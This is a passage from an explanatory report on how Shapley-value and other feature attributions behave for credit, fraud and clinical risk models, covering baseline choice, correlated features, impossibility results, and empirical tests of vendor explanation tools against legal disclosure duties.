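| US credit refusal | Lender | Applicant | Specific principal reasons, or the right to request them, within 30 days | In force |
| US refusal involving a credit report | Lender | Applicant | The agency's name and the right to dispute errors; any credit score used and its key factors in order | In force |
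| Colorado loan or account denial | Bank | Customer | That it used AI, the data the AI used, and how to correct it | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU decision that rests solely on automated processing | Lender or credit agency that made it | The person, on request | The procedure and principles it actually applied to her data | In force |
| EU consumer credit with any automated assessment | Lender | Consumer, on request | A clear explanation, with human intervention and a review | From 20 November 2026 |
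| EU high-risk credit scoring | Lender | Affected person, on request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | From 2 December 2027, on the safer reading |
| UK payment delayed for suspected fraud | Bank | Customer | The delay and its reasons, unless this would be unlawful | In force |
| US suspicious activity report | Bank | Treasury's financial crime unit, never the customer | What happened and why it looked suspicious | In force |
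| US decision support exempt from device rules | Software vendor | Clinician | Enough to review the basis of a recommendation independently | In force; guidance revised January 2026 |
| US certified health records | Developer | Hospital users | Source attributes of each predictive tool it supplies | From 1 January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |

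## What the mathematics allows an attribution to say

A Shapley value is calculated from only a model, a case and a background. Readers often infer more from it, and may assume that the feature with the longest bar in a chart of these values matters most, that changing it would change the decision, or that it caused the risk. None of these inferences follows from the definition, though some hold for particular kinds of model. Models with two or three features are enough to show where each one fails.

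### Compared with whom

Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.5 × utilisation + 4 × inquiries, with utilisation as a percentage. An applicant with 70% utilisation and 5 recent inquiries scores 55. For a linear model like this one, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the background average, $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*).

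| Reference applicant | Reference score | Gap | Utilisation | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% utilisation, 2 inquiries | 33 | 22 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 30% utilisation, 2 inquiries | 23 | 32 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

The main reason for her score is inquiries in the first row and utilisation in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same in both. Both rows are correct. The first explains why she scores 22 points more than somebody with 50% utilisation, and the second explains why she scores 32 points more than somebody with 30%.

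Two lenders with the same scorecard but different customers could therefore send the same applicant letters with different main reasons. A single lender could also change the main reason it gives her by refreshing its background sample, without changing the model.

### Ways to leave a feature out

A single reference applicant is only one way to fill in the features that a group leaves out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, set out three. The fixed version uses one baseline, and the marginal version averages over a background sample, as in the earlier formula for $v_x(S)$. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the applicant on the features in $S$, the group that counts as present:

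$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal version ignores the values that are present when it fills in the others, so it may score an applicant with a 25-year credit history as if she were 19. The conditional version would draw her age from people who also have 25-year histories. *DynSHAP* (2026), a paper on models of survival over time, says that marginal values concern what the model would predict if someone set a feature to a given value, while conditional values concern what it would predict for a realistic case with that value. In general, the two agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in credit and clinical data.

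The taxonomy that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used in their fraud study has several more versions:

| Version | What stands in for an absent feature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One reference value | Very sensitive to the choice of reference |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | Ignores which values are common |
| Marginal | Values from a past case, whatever the present features are | Can create impossible combinations |
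| Joint-marginal | Each value from a separately drawn past case | Breaks every link between features |
| Conditional | Values from past cases that match on the present features | Hard to estimate with many features |
| Filtered | Values from past cases with a chosen output, such as approved applications | Mixes attribution with a contrast between groups |
| Counterfactual search | Values from altered cases built to reach a different output | Unstable and slow to compute |

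Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". Chen and colleagues write that the original SHAP paper defined the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one. Specialists still disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant and as the one the most widely used software computes. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as the standard. An analyst whose software uses a common SHAP package is probably looking at marginal values, but she would have to ask to be sure.

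### True to the model or true to the data

The two versions can differ on whether a feature matters at all. For example, a model might use only utilisation, adding 10 points for each standard deviation above the average. The lender also records how many of an applicant's cards are near their limit, and this count has a correlation of 0.8 with utilisation. An applicant is one standard deviation above average on both.

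Marginal values give utilisation 10 and the card count 0. For conditional values, assume that both features are normally distributed. Given only the card count, her expected utilisation is 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the expected score is 8. The card count therefore adds 8 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, which averages to 4. Utilisation adds 10 if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, which averages to 6. The card count thus receives 40% of the total attribution, although the model does not use it.

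This is consistent with Shapley's rule, since knowing the card count changes the expected score, but it breaks a stricter condition that Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi proposed, under which any feature the model ignores must receive zero. Chen and colleagues found the effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Marginal values gave body mass index no importance, while conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with the features in the model.

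Critics of the marginal version reply that it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as the 19-year-old with 25 years of credit, and that the model's outputs for them may mean little because the training data contained nothing similar. Chen and colleagues, two of whom created SHAP, think the choice should depend on the purpose. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

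They tried both the marginal and the conditional rankings on two tasks. For lending, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The second task was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to drugs. The researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment needs to find the genes that affect the response, and doesn't care which of two correlated genes a particular model used.

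The argument for using marginal or fixed-baseline values in a denial letter seems strong, and it rests more on the law than on the LendingClub test. Regulation B requires the letter to give the factors "actually considered or scored", and the card count was not scored. Conditional values are more useful inside the bank, where they can help developers check for proxies. If a protected characteristic was left out of the model but still gets a nonzero value, the model may be using other features as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues concede that plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

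### Inputs that share credit

Correlated features cause a different problem when the model uses all of them, because each can rank below a feature that contributes less than the group does. Suppose the model has three near-duplicate measures of utilisation (this month's, the three-month average and the highest on any card), each with an attribution of 6, while inquiries have 8. Inquiries rank first, even though the utilisation measures together account for 18, more than twice as much.

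The letter then depends on the order of the software's steps. If it converts features to reason codes and adds up the points for each code, utilisation ranks first with 18 points. If it sorts the features first and converts them afterwards, inquiries rank first, and utilisation may take the next three places and push out reasons that the applicant needed to see.

Nair and colleagues suggest treating strongly correlated features as one from the start, partly because varying them separately produces cases outside the data, where the model is unreliable. In an additive model, the group's attribution equals the sum of its members' attributions, but interactions can make the two differ. If three features add 30 points only when all three are present, each receives 10. If two of them enter the calculation as a single unit, that unit receives 15 rather than the 20 its members receive separately.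 The explanation therefore depends partly on which features the developer decides to group.

How a model divides weight between similar inputs can also depend on chance. Training usually involves random choices, so if annual income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one run may give more weight to income and the next to the ratio, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable when the lender retrains, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The proof is short and has been checked by computer. If two equally good models use income and the ratio in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must put income first for one and second for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. The ranking can avoid this conflict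 only by declaring a tie, which makes it incomplete.

The theorem concerns a feature's importance to a model as a whole, not one applicant's list. The three researchers say it is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes correct Shapley values for each model. The instability comes from the model. If a lender deployed the run that relied on income, it can truthfully give income as a reason, even though an equally good model would have produced a different letter.

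Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. In a letter to an individual applicant, such an average is accurate only if the lender also scores applicants with the average of those models. It is then exact, because the Shapley values of the averaged model are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values.

### Two refusals with the same attribution

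Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past default or high utilisation, and an applicant has both. The baseline is someone with neither. Adding the default first changes the decision from 0 (approve) to 1 (refuse), and adding it second changes nothing, so the default receives the average, ½. Utilisation also receives ½. Another lender refuses only people who have both problems. For the same applicant and baseline, each feature changes nothing when added first and changes the decision from 0 to 1 when added second, so each again receives ½.

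| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither present | Approve | Approve |
| Default only | Refuse | Approve |
| High utilisation only | Refuse | Approve |
| Both present | Refuse | Refuse |
| Attribution to each feature | ½ | ½ |
| If she pays down her cards | Still refused | Approved |

Her two letters would look the same, but only one would help her. More sampling or computing wouldn't fix this, because both attributions are already exact.

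Listing sets of features would distinguish the two lenders. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses two kinds. A sufficient set is a minimal group of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and a change set is a minimal group whose alteration could reverse it. At the lender where either problem is enough, the default and utilisation are each a sufficient set on their own, and the only change set contains both. At the other lender, the only sufficient set contains both, and each is a change set on its own.

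Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no such set, and they show that an irrelevant feature can still receive a Shapley value other than zero. One of their examples translates easily into lending. A bank judges its existing customers only by their repayment record with the bank, and judges newcomers only by their credit bureau file. An existing customer with a bad record and a clean bureau file applies, and the bank refuses her. The bureau file is irrelevant, because the bank doesn't consult it for existing customers. If all combinations of the three yes-or-no features are equally likely, the average approval rate is ½, and the Shapley formula divides the fall from ½ to 0 like this:

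- bad record with the bank: −3/8
- being an existing customer: −1/4
- clean bureau file: +1/8

A defender of Shapley values would say that +1/8 is right, because Shapley values average over states of partial knowledge, and a clean bureau file does make approval more likely when we don't yet know whether the applicant is a customer. Huang and Marques-Silva would answer that she *is* a customer, so the file made no difference in her case. Both statements are true, but they use different meanings of "important". Huang and Marques-Silva's meaning is more useful to someone trying to understand her own refusal.

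The abstract of their paper states that Shapley values "will necessarily yield provably misleading information", but the paper proves this only for some classifiers and predictions. The proof also covers only yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely. Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), says that NeurIPS rejected it and recommends that readers look at the public reviews. The rejection does not affect the example's arithmetic, which anyone can check by hand.

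An attribution of zero can also be misleading. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a cancelling effect, in which a feature that influences the decision receives little or no attribution. If a feature adds 10 points when it enters first and subtracts 10 when it enters second, its average is zero, and a fraud analyst would see no bar for it.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns the problem of identical attributions into a general result covering every method with two properties, which it calls completeness and linearity. Completeness, called efficiency above, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the background average. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only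 on its own function. SHAP has both properties.

A small model shows how the proof works. Suppose a score depends only on utilisation, and an applicant at 50% scores 40. Between 45% and 55%, the score either rises steadily from 35 to 45 or falls steadily from 45 to 35. Everywhere else it is a constant $c$. One tenth of the background applicants are spread evenly between 45% and 55%, and their average score is 40 in both versions. The rest score $c$. The attribution to utilisation is then

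$$40 - (0.1 \times 40 + 0.9c) = 36 - 0.9c$$

With $c = 20$ the attribution is 18, whether the score rises or falls with utilisation near the applicant. If she pays her cards down to 45%, her score falls to 35 in the first case and rises to 45 in the second. With $c = 40$ the attribution is zero in both cases, though the score changes with utilisation. By choosing $c$, a developer could produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

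The theorem treats the reader's task as a test between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, with only the attribution to go on. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which she recognises each behaviour correctly, taken over the worst model of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and someone who tosses a coin, scoring 0.5 on both, does as well as that.

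The theorem's assumptions matter more than its inequality. Some of the background must lie outside the neighbourhood, which is nearly always true. The model class must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and almost any way further off. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, so for them an attribution does reveal the direction. The theorem does not strictly cover boosted trees, because they produce steps where it assumes sloping lines, but a tree model could reproduce the utilisation example by using small steps in place of the slopes.

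The guarantee also concerns the worst case. A reader could do better than chance if she knew that the lender's model belonged to some well-behaved group. Credit models often do, which gives defenders a good reply. Nair and colleagues want lenders to fit monotone models, in which higher utilisation can never lower the risk score, so the applicant knows that paying down her cards cannot raise it. She still doesn't know whether paying them down will lower it, because a monotone model that stays flat between 45% and 55% utilisation can give the same attribution as one that rises over that range.

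Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated the objection that the theorem covers only worst cases. They proved that even for a simple family of curves, which is too limited for the theorem to apply, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time on average. They also tested trained networks on real data and found that SHAP was often close to guessing.

The theorem is about what complete and linear attribution methods fail to reveal. Later papers have misstated it. Caraker and colleagues, for example, summarise it as a proof that no method can be both complete and linear, but SHAP and others are both.

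As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model. To learn whether a feature affects the score near a particular applicant, an analyst can change it slightly several times and see whether the score moves. They calculate that checking ten features together, for a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. For a single feature their formula gives five runs, which an underwriter's software could do while she reads the file. The output of boosted trees can jump, so the formula guarantees nothing for them, but rerunning the model at the exact value that interests the applicant always gives the model's score at that value.

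### The model and the world

Even a faithful attribution that predicted how the score responds would describe the score, not the default, fraud or illness that the score is meant to predict. Supplementary oxygen was among the drivers of the deterioration score for the man recovering from bowel surgery. If a nurse took the oxygen away, his score might well fall, but he would be in more danger. The model learned that patients on extra oxygen tend to be sicker, which is true and useful even though the oxygen did not make them sick.

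In credit and fraud models, changing a feature can also change the score without changing the outcome. A new phone doesn't cause fraud, and a fraudster who learns that new phones raise the score can use an old one. An applicant who waits for an old inquiry to drop off her file may get a better score without becoming any more likely to repay.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "interventional". Supporters of marginal values, such as Dominik Janzing and colleagues, defend them as causal. They are causal in one sense, since changing a number that enters the model changes its output, but that is an intervention on the software. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this from the effect of changing something about the person. They point out that attributions measure that effect only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are true even less often.

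### Whether the decision was wrong

People who receive an explanation often want to use it to challenge the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods give them very little help in doing so. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A loan applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change, while one contesting it believes that she would have repaid and needs evidence that the lender was wrong.

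The usual hope is that an explanation will expose something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a case from a public set of German credit records. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, and would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made her safer. (They had let the tree overfit on purpose. It was right 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time.)

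If two nearly identical applicants deserve the same answer, the absurdity proves that one of the two answers is wrong, but that could be the imaginary approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove theorems to this effect for LIME, for counterfactual explanations (the smallest change that would reverse a decision) and for Anchors, a method that finds a rule sufficient for the decision. In each case, an explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition proves only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant.

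In their counterexample for LIME, an applicant's true probability of repayment is $x$, between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The lender's model estimates $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ otherwise. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME accurately reports that the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, though it should rise. The model also estimates her probability as 0.8 instead of 0.6. Yet it correctly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

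Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, where they dismiss one variant because it relies on the model's predictions for people far from the applicant. A simpler argument applies to every variant. The calculation doesn't use actual outcomes, so two applicants with the same recorded data get identical Shapley values from the same model, even if one has a true risk of 5% and the other 50%. An analyst may find those values suspicious because of something she knows from elsewhere, but then the evidence comes from her outside knowledge.

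Freiesleben and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- Equally good models disagree about the applicant. If the lender retrains its model 100 times and 30 versions would approve her while 70 refuse, then a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, because it is wrong 30% of the time if she should be refused and 70% of the time if she should be approved.
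- Her data are wrong, and the model reverses its decision once someone corrects them. To find this out she needs to see her data and to be able to run the model on other values.
- A relevant fact lies outside the model altogether, such as a signed contract for a new job.

They admit that this would be expensive, since lenders would have to train and vet many models, and that access to the model could expose trade secrets. The 30% figure also assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the version it deployed.

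Despite this argument, attributions can still help someone with a complaint, since a faithful list can point her to the entry to check, as it did for the applicant with somebody else's missed payments on her file. Counterfactuals are weaker for this purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls them an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. For example, "You would have been approved with utilisation below 40%" can be true of a file that contains a stranger's missed payments without pointing to them.

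### A baseline to fit the question

The best way to defend attributions involves accepting most of these examples. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want anyone who reports attributions to state the reference and the definition of absence along with the numbers. On this view, the two rows of the first table don't contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions, and the mistake is to report an attribution without stating which question it answers.

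Nair and colleagues apply this to refusals by comparing a declined applicant with someone the lender would accept. They consider the best or median values of each feature, the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant, and the nearest such point she can reach by changing only the features she can change.

Suppose the lender in the opening example accepts scores of 45 or less, and the applicant can pay down her cards but cannot erase inquiries. The nearest acceptable point she can reach is 50% utilisation with all 5 inquiries. Against that reference, utilisation receives the whole 10-point gap and inquiries receive nothing, although inquiries ranked first against the reference of 50% utilisation and 2 inquiries. Choosing the reference this way also works for the lender that refuses for either a default or high utilisation. When the applicant is compared with herself after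 paying down her cards, utilisation correctly receives zero.

When only one feature differs from the reference, the Shapley formula assigns it the whole score difference, which is the current score minus the score with that feature set to its reference value. This is the direct query Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, so defenders and critics of attributions use the same calculation in this case.

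Nair and colleagues see practical drawbacks. The lender estimates its boundary between approval and refusal from data, so the nearest acceptable point is uncertain. If every applicant has her own reference, the lender may also struggle to explain to two customers why their letters differ. And because the lender chooses the reference, it may choose one that produces the reasons it prefers to give. An applicant can't detect this if her letter doesn't mention the reference. A phrase such as "compared with a typical approved applicant" would at least tell her which comparison the lender had made.

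## Computational tests of attributions on credit and other risk models

Small examples show how an attribution can mislead, but not how often this happens with the models that lenders use. To measure this, researchers run attribution methods on thousands of loan applications or other records and score the results automatically. Choosing what to score them against is hard because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a decision made by a model with several hundred features.

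### Seven vendors and four credit card models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) tested commercial tools from Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI, plus several open-source tools that the research team ran itself. FinRegLab and the two Stanford business school professors first published the test in April 2022 and updated it in July 2023. The team trained four models on a US credit bureau's records from 2009 to 2017: a logistic regression with more than forty features, a small neural network, gradient-boosted trees, and a large neural network with several hundred features. All the companies explained the same four models, so any differences in their explanations came from the tools. Blattner and Spiess had funding from Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm Flourish Ventures.

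The team had no correct answers to compare the explanations against, so it tested them by changing inputs. It changed the values of the features that a tool had named as drivers of a high risk score and reran the model. Then it did the same with features chosen at random, and with features closely correlated with the named ones. Suppose a declined applicant has a predicted risk of 14%. If changing the four named features lowers it to 6%, while changing four random ones lowers it only to 13%, the tool has identified features that the model relies on.

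The best tools passed this test on both simple and complex models. With the worst tools, changing the features they identified had less effect on the prediction than changing other features, and sometimes moved it in an unexpected direction. FinRegLab reports that the gap between good and bad tools was usually widest for complex models, which most need post-hoc explanations. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from one of the seven vendors, quotes the study's finding that the high-fidelity tools all used some version of SHAP. But some other SHAP tools did poorly, which FinRegLab suggests was due to differences in implementation and sampling. A lender therefore can't tell whether a product has high fidelity just from knowing that it uses SHAP.

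No tool was best at every task, probably because denial letters, fair-lending reviews and risk management concern different quantities. For example, missed payments could explain most refusals but little of the gap between two groups, if both miss payments equally often.

The fair-lending results were also discouraging for attributions. The traditional approach is to find the few features that contribute most to a disparity and then drop or adjust them. In these tests, this made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches that generated many alternative models gave much better combinations of accuracy and fairness, and they didn't require explaining the original model first.

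Tools with high fidelity also tended to agree with one another, but less so on complex models. Much of the remaining disagreement disappeared when the team grouped related features, such as delinquencies of 30, 60 and 90 days. This supports the common practice of converting features into broader reason codes before ranking them.

The test favours methods like SHAP because, like them, it replaces feature values and records how the output changes. It also sets a fairly low standard. A tool that named the second, fifth, seventh and ninth most influential features out of several hundred would easily beat a random choice, but the applicant's letter would leave out the main reason.

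Still, the same check can catch serious faults in a deployed system. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a risk-scoring system whose attributions repeatedly pointed to geography. When someone changed the geography input, the prediction barely changed. By then, engineers had been debugging the wrong feature and the audit files contained a false account of the model. This is one practitioner's anecdote, with no data, but the check needed only a few reruns of the model.

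### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A lender choosing between a logistic regression and boosted trees usually compares their accuracy. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how much that choice also affects feature attributions. The researcher trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression three times on each of 24 public datasets, including three on credit and bank marketing and three on health. Average accuracy ranged from 79% for the logistic regression to 83% for the best tree model.

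The study then kept only the cases on which all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68%, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of pairs, and in 8% the models shared none of their top three. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

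The consequences are clearest in a census dataset used to predict whether someone has a high income. For people on whom the two models agreed, the boosted trees relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied mostly on education, sex and age. A fairness reviewer would see sex among the top three features for the logistic regression, but probably not for the boosted trees.

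The 35.4% figure may overstate the problem. The study counted two predictions as the same if they fell on the same side of a threshold, so one model might put an applicant's risk at 51% and another at 95%, and we would expect their attributions to differ. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the calculations. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both on five datasets, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's straight-line approximations, which make any two models look more alike, but using the same method for both could also explain it.

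Thackshanaramana regards a smaller experiment as the central result. With identical training data on 20 datasets, boosted trees and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two sets of boosted trees trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana concludes that chance in training explains none of the disagreement. But the models used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so changing the seed should produce the same model. The comparison therefore does not show how much a lender's reasons might change when it retrains on new data or with sampling turned on.

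Two models' explanations can differ without either being wrong, as the mathematics already showed. The study's practical lesson is that reasons can change when a lender replaces its model, even for applicants whose decision stays the same. The study also proposes scoring each case by the average correlation between the rankings of several models. When four models agreed closely (above 0.7), a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when they agreed poorly (below 0.5). The thresholds came from the same data as these percentages, so a lender would need to check them on its own models.

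Changing the model can remove a reason that a credit applicant would want to know. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained several models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. A previous default on the applicant's credit file had one of the largest coefficients in their logistic regression, but it ranked sixteenth out of seventeen features in their most accurate model, a combination of boosted trees and a neural network. Past defaults still mattered, but the more complex model used the loan grade instead, which according to Pratama and Tseng already reflects the applicant's credit history. A letter giving "loan grade" as the reason would be faithful to that model, but the applicant would not learn that an old default had affected the grade.

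### When the methods disagree

Attribution methods can also disagree about a single model. Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP on 100 applications and LIME on 50, and averaged the results into two overall rankings. The two top tens had eight features in common, but the two top threes shared only one, and LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. A denial letter has room for about four reasons, so agreement on the top ten is not much help. (Researchers have also shown that a developer can deliberately build a model whose attributions hide what it relies on.)

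One way to find out which attribution method a lender should trust is to test the methods on synthetic data for which the right answer is known. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) does this to compare a new method with four established ones. The new method multiplies a feature's distance from the average by a filtered estimate of the model's slope. Katakam, who invented it, works at Credit Karma, a consumer finance company.

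Each artificial dataset had 5,000 cases and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. In one dataset the effects were straight lines, in another they were curves with a few interactions, and in the third most of them were interactions. A neural network learned each dataset, and the study compared every method's ranking with the true one, again using Spearman's correlation:

| Method | Straight lines | Curves | Interactions |
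|---|---|---|---|
| Katakam's method | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

LIME fits linear models, so, as expected, it did well when the true relationship was linear and badly when it was not. SHAP did better, but when features interacted, fewer than half of the features it ranked highest were the right ones. It also gave about half of its attribution to features that had no effect on the outcome. If a lender's model behaved like this, a letter giving four reasons for a credit decision would typically include about two unrelated to default.

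The benchmark is a flawed way to compare the methods because its "true" attributions describe the formula that generated the data, not what the neural network learned from it. If the network wrongly relied on an irrelevant feature, an attribution that correctly showed this would score lower. Katakam reduces this problem by leaving out cases that the network got wrong, but a network can reach the right answer for partly wrong reasons. For curves and interactions, the "true" values are also slopes multiplied by inputs, which is the general form of Katakam's own method but a different quantity from a Shapley value.

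The new method lost its lead on real data. Katakam took the features that each method ranked highest, replaced their values with averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell, with a bigger fall indicating a better ranking. On data from 30,000 credit card customers, LIME did best, narrowly ahead of SHAP, and Katakam's method came third of five. On census data it came last. All the differences were small, and Katakam concludes that no method dominates.

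The credit card result is weaker evidence because the model was hardly using its features. It was right 77.4% of the time. About 22% of the customers in this well-known dataset defaulted, so predicting that nobody would default is right about 78% of the time. The model had so little accuracy to lose that removing its top-ranked features can't show much about which attribution method ranks features better.

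### Whether the named reasons could change the decision

A refused applicant may care less about faithfulness than about what to do next. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether changing the features that SHAP and LIME rank highest would help her get approved. They define a feature's responsiveness as the share of the values she could reach for it that would lead to approval.

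In one illustration, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused a loan. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Adding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. She can't change her age to get the loan, so age scores 0. The method also accounts for the side effects of a change, so lengthening an account history by three years makes the applicant three years older.

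Cheon and colleagues used three public lending datasets: home equity credit applications released by the scoring company FICO, a set of German loans, and the large Give Me Some Credit dataset. They trained several models on each and listed the top four features by SHAP and by LIME for every applicant a model refused. All figures in the table are percentages of the refused applicants.

| Data and model | No change would help | Changing one feature would be enough | SHAP lists such a feature | LIME lists such a feature |
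|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 53.1 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| German loans, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| German loans, boosted trees | 11.8 | 68.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 11.5 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 58.2 |

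On the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP lists for the logistic regression contained no feature that would have changed the decision on its own. Most of this is due to the model, because for 59% of refused applicants no change to a single feature would have been enough. For the other 41%, SHAP listed at least one feature that would have been enough in a little over half of cases. On Give Me Some Credit, it did so for about three quarters of the refused applicants who had such a feature. On the German data, about seven in ten refused applicants had one, but SHAP listed almost none. Applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features in that dataset, and SHAP does not account for whether a feature can be changed.

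Leaving out features that nobody can change only partly solves the problem. With the home equity logistic regression, 70.3% of SHAP lists still contained nothing useful, because a feature that people can change in principle may not affect the decision for a particular applicant.

Even a useful feature may imply the wrong advice. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset with finer-grained data, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The boosted trees would have approved her at 66%, rejected her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could have got the loan by earning at least 581 less. After a letter that listed "credit utilisation" or "income", the first applicant would reduce her utilisation past a value that worked, and the second would try to earn more instead of less. Fewer than 7% of the explanations included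 even one feature for which a change in the expected direction would lead to approval and keep doing so past some threshold.

None of this shows that the attributions were unfaithful. A past bankruptcy can be the true main reason for a refusal, and US law requires the lender to say so even though the applicant can't undo it. Cheon and colleagues propose listing features by responsiveness instead, and their lists contain only useful features in 100% of cases. The method guarantees this result, because it lists only features that score above zero and produces no list for applicants who have no such features. Used alone, such a list could leave out the principal reasons that Regulation B requires. A lender could send both lists, under separate headings.

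The figures probably overstate what applicants can do. The researchers excluded only impossible changes, such as getting younger. A score of 1 for income means that any permitted change would work, but the applicant may not be able to find a better-paid job. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers counted only single changes as useful, and many people pay down a card and close an account in the same month.

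### The dispute over constrained models

Companies that sell credit models disagree about whether lenders should explain complex models at all. One side argues for models that are understandable by design. A common technique, which Nair and colleagues recommend, is to make the model monotone, so that higher utilisation can never lower the risk score. In a neural network, a developer can do this by requiring every weight on the paths from utilisation to the output to be zero or positive, and using units whose output never falls when their input rises. The model could not then approve an applicant at 66% utilisation but refuse the same applicant at 55%.

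Zest AI takes the opposing view. It sells lenders machine-learning models along with the Shapley-based method that explains them, so it would lose business if regulators or banks insisted on simpler models. It names two opponents, Agus Sudjianto and Scott Zoldi. Sudjianto was at Wells Fargo, a bank that builds its own models, when he did the work Zest cites. Nair and colleagues also worked there. Zoldi is an executive at FICO, which sells credit scores and competes with Zest for lenders' business.

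Zest's best argument is that simplicity is less useful than it sounds. Even a traditional scorecard may have a few dozen features, some of them ratios of several quantities, so lenders use software to calculate and check its reason codes, as they do for any other model. Zest also says that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", which harms borrowers who would have repaid.

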